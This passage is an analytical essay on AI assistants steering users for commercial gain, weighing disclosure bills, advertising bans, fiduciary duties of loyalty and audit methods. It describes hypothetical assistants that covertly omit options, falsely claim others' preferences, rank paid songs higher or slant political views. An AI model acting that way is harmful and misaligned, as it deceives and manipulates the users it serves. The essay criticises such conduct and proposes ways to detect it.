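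That seems right about the company's duty, but "manipulation" is too strong a word for an effect that nobody knew about and the software wasn't optimizing for. The company's ignorance protects it only for a while. Lange argues that a developer who could detect a harmful pattern and doesn't look already breaches a duty of care, because users who see one exchange at a time can't detect a drift that is obvious in the combined data.

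A general notice would also help more here than it does for payments, because a training goal affects every song on the list. If the service let her choose a list built only on fit, she could act on the notice.

Recommending a recipe can be acceptable or manipulative, depending on how the assistant does it. An assistant that suggests lentils instead of sausages leaves the decision to the user if it explains that it favours healthier dishes and also offers the sausage recipe. If it omits the sausage recipe without telling her, or falsely claims that most people now prefer lentils, it manipulates her, even if she lives longer as a result. Saving a life might justify that, but making one dinner healthier hardly does. The case is different if the user asked the assistant in advance to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, because she chose that goal herself.

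The political case is realistic. Gârbacea cites 2023 research in which language models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated and Western groups than to those of other groups. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which biased models shifted people's opinions even against their party loyalties. A shift too small for any one person to notice could still matter, since 1% of an electorate of 100 million is a million voters.

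Since later approval proves little here, an auditor should look at what the assistant did. The auditor could, for example, ask it matching questions from opposite sides of an issue and compare the evidence it offers and omits. To measure the effect on people, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the ordinary assistant or a more balanced version, then question them months later. Studying volunteers is better than using the company's logs, because monitoring every customer's political values would create a new danger. Lange acknowledges that the duty to look for harm raises this problem, because developers must build the means to watch users more closely before they can notice what users can't.

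### Is disclosure enough?

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in August 2026, would extend the American tradition of sponsorship announcements to chatbots. Magaziner's press release, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), presents the bill as applying the same transparency principle as radio and television, and lists endorsements from the National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates. OpenAI also relies on disclosure, and promises that advertisements won't affect ChatGPT's answers. It argues that labelled advertisements pay for wider access to its models, and it lets users find out why they are seeing a particular advertisement.

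The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require much more than a label. An operator with over 50,000 monthly users would have to disclose any deal that influenced an answer, even if only through a ranking or an omission. The notice would have to state the kind of deal and be visible without scrolling. Users could ask whether a deal had affected any answer in the conversation, and the operator would have to keep an internal register of its deals. An injured user could claim her actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That would make a small claim like Capolongo's more worthwhile to bring, although the bill doesn't mention arbitration terms like those that kept hers out of court.

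Its definition of a commercial arrangement is broad enough to include a lower royalty in return for recommendations. But it covers only third-party sponsorship, so it would not address the listening-time case. People may also see a notice and be persuaded anyway. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the usual disclosure is necessary but far from sufficient. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that ordinary sponsorship notices fall short because they are designed to label an identifiable advertisement, whereas payment can shape everything an assistant writes. The right to ask about a deal is a partial remedy, but only for people who already suspect one.

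### Should paid steering inside advice be illegal?

Anthropic keeps all advertising out of its assistant. In *Claude is a space to think*, it gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would consider stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic also rules out advertisements beside the conversation, because they give a company an incentive to prolong it. The company concedes that opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems, but expects that advertising would tend to spread once introduced.

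Anthropic set this policy for its own product and doesn't ask for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI each take a position that suits the way they make money. Subscriptions still give a company an incentive to keep people talking, since customers who use an assistant often are presumably more likely to renew.

Campaigners do want a legal ban to protect children. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in March 2026, would prohibit chatbot advertising to minors and manipulative features that maximise engagement, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation that supports it. EPIC's letter to senators, *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), argues that companies should not be able to exploit a child's trust in a chatbot to influence what the child "wants or buys". The case for a ban is strongest for children because disclosure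 works only if the user can understand it, and a nine-year-old who thinks of a chatbot as a friend probably can't.

For adults, the usual objection is cost. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. A tighter cap on advertising reduces the damage to answers but also reduces the revenue that pays for their quality, and the platform redesigns its plans in response. A total ban could therefore leave some users worse off. But a ban on paid steering inside answers would still allow labelled advertisements next to them, which is how OpenAI says it already earns its advertising revenue. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would require the part of a system that makes recommendations to be kept separate from the company's commercial goals.

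A ban of this kind would go beyond the six questions, which permit paid steering that a user knows about and can refuse. It could still be the better law, because if notices inside a conversation usually fail, a ban is simpler than deciding whether each notice was good enough.

### Does an assistant owe its user loyalty?

A doctor or lawyer is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies whose chatbots present themselves as advisers should accept a similar duty. These companies would have to disclose conflicts of interest, eliminate them or decline to answer. A chatbot on a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when asked about small-business loans.

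Lange's argument is more detailed:

1. Developers control things that matter to users, including their time, attention and ability to make decisions.
2. Users can't check how developers exercise that control, and come to rely on it over months of use.
3. By designing an assistant that appears to act for the user, a developer undertakes to do so, even if the terms of service deny it.
4. A person who makes such an undertaking, and on whom others reasonably rely, owes them loyalty.

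Lange's argument depends mostly on its third step. An assistant that remembers a listener's tastes and speaks warmly about finding songs for her invites her to think that it is on her side. A plain ranked list does this much less, so the argument applies better to the assistant than to an ordinary playlist.

Lange would have companies eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by keeping records that outsiders can review. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. This duty is demanding because Lange also thinks it is hard, with current methods, to separate engagement from what commercial assistants learn in training. Taken literally, it could require some of these assistants to be shut down.

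Lange notes the objections that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019 against an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users when its business conflicted with their interests, or that anyone could enforce the duty at that scale. They also feared that the label would displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and by offering it as a complement to regulation. That helps with the last objection, but a conflict between a company's core business and its users' interests is just as difficult to resolve for an assistant as for a social network.

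Loyalty is a broader standard than the absence of manipulation. It forbids even the payment that changed nothing, and it handles the listening-time case better than disclosure does. But its breadth means it can't replace the six questions, since a disloyal company may have manipulated nobody. A loyal company could also deceive its users for their own good, although Lange's separate duty of candour is meant to prevent that.

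### Does only harm matter?

Buccafusco and García come closest to this position in their defence of paid music promotion, where they argue that hearing one undeserving song does little harm to anyone. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems also requires significant harm. This requirement makes practical sense because regulators have limited staff, and a fake investment adviser deserves their attention more than a biased playlist.

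Harm is a sensible guide to penalties and priorities, but a poor test of whether manipulation has occurred. A company could secretly steer listeners a great deal without drawing complaints, because listeners never hear the songs that the paid ones displaced. The harm may also be mostly lost trust, which is hard to trace to any one recommendation.

### Art, paternalism and the unknowable

These criteria allow for art and education because neither a large effect nor an emotional one is a fault under the rule. Composers can use tension and surprise to move people who aren't reasoning about it, and good teachers can change what their pupils think is worth hearing. People who go to a tragedy know that it may make them cry, and nobody tells them that the deaths on stage are real. A school pupil may not have chosen to study Beethoven, but the teacher has an educational purpose and can explain it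 to her and her parents. If a record company secretly paid the teacher to choose one recording over another, that choice would fail the test, as would an undisclosed product placement in a film, and both verdicts seem fair.

The charge of paternalism is stronger. The rule doesn't rank folk above electronic music, and a listener who likes sponsored songs may keep them. But someone has to decide what counts as exploiting a weakness, and people differ. One user finds a daily reminder about her unfinished novel cruel, while another pays for one. Gârbacea argues that a single standard based on average preferences suits the majority and imposes its norms on everyone else. Letting each user choose how hard her assistant may push avoids much of this problem, as long as companies can't also persuade her to give up her right to know who is paying.

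Erickson faces the same criticism in the case of a user who asks for advice on vaping. An adviser with a duty to protect her health might refuse, but Erickson thinks the assistant should answer and mention the risks. This matches the conclusion about the lentils, where the assistant may state its view but must leave the choice to the user.

The questions that decide whether there was manipulation mostly concern the software, which can be tested repeatedly. An auditor could submit the same Friday request 1,000 times with the label's payment and 1,000 times without it. If the label's song came top in 30 per cent of the first set and 10 per cent of the second, the payment's influence would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4. Only the question of how much the assistant changed the listener's taste depends on what her taste would have been without it, which nobody can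 know. Random assignment can estimate the change for a group, though not for her, and the answer affects only how serious the case is.

Rerunning the software works less well if a sponsor's influence is built into the model. The House bill covers training data that a third party supplied or paid for under a deal, but an auditor can't switch that data off. The comparison would require a second model trained without it, which could be very expensive. Qiu and Mei also warn that commercial slant and a model's own biases both work through emphasis and omission, so it can be hard to tell them apart from the text.

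In such cases the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. A listener with a Friday playlist can't show how a company trained its model, but the company can keep records and let independent reviewers examine them. Lange proposes a similar rule, under which a developer who says monitoring isn't feasible but never submits that claim to outside review hasn't met a reasonable standard of care. If the same rule applied to hidden interests, a company with no record of why its assistant favoured one label couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knows the reason.
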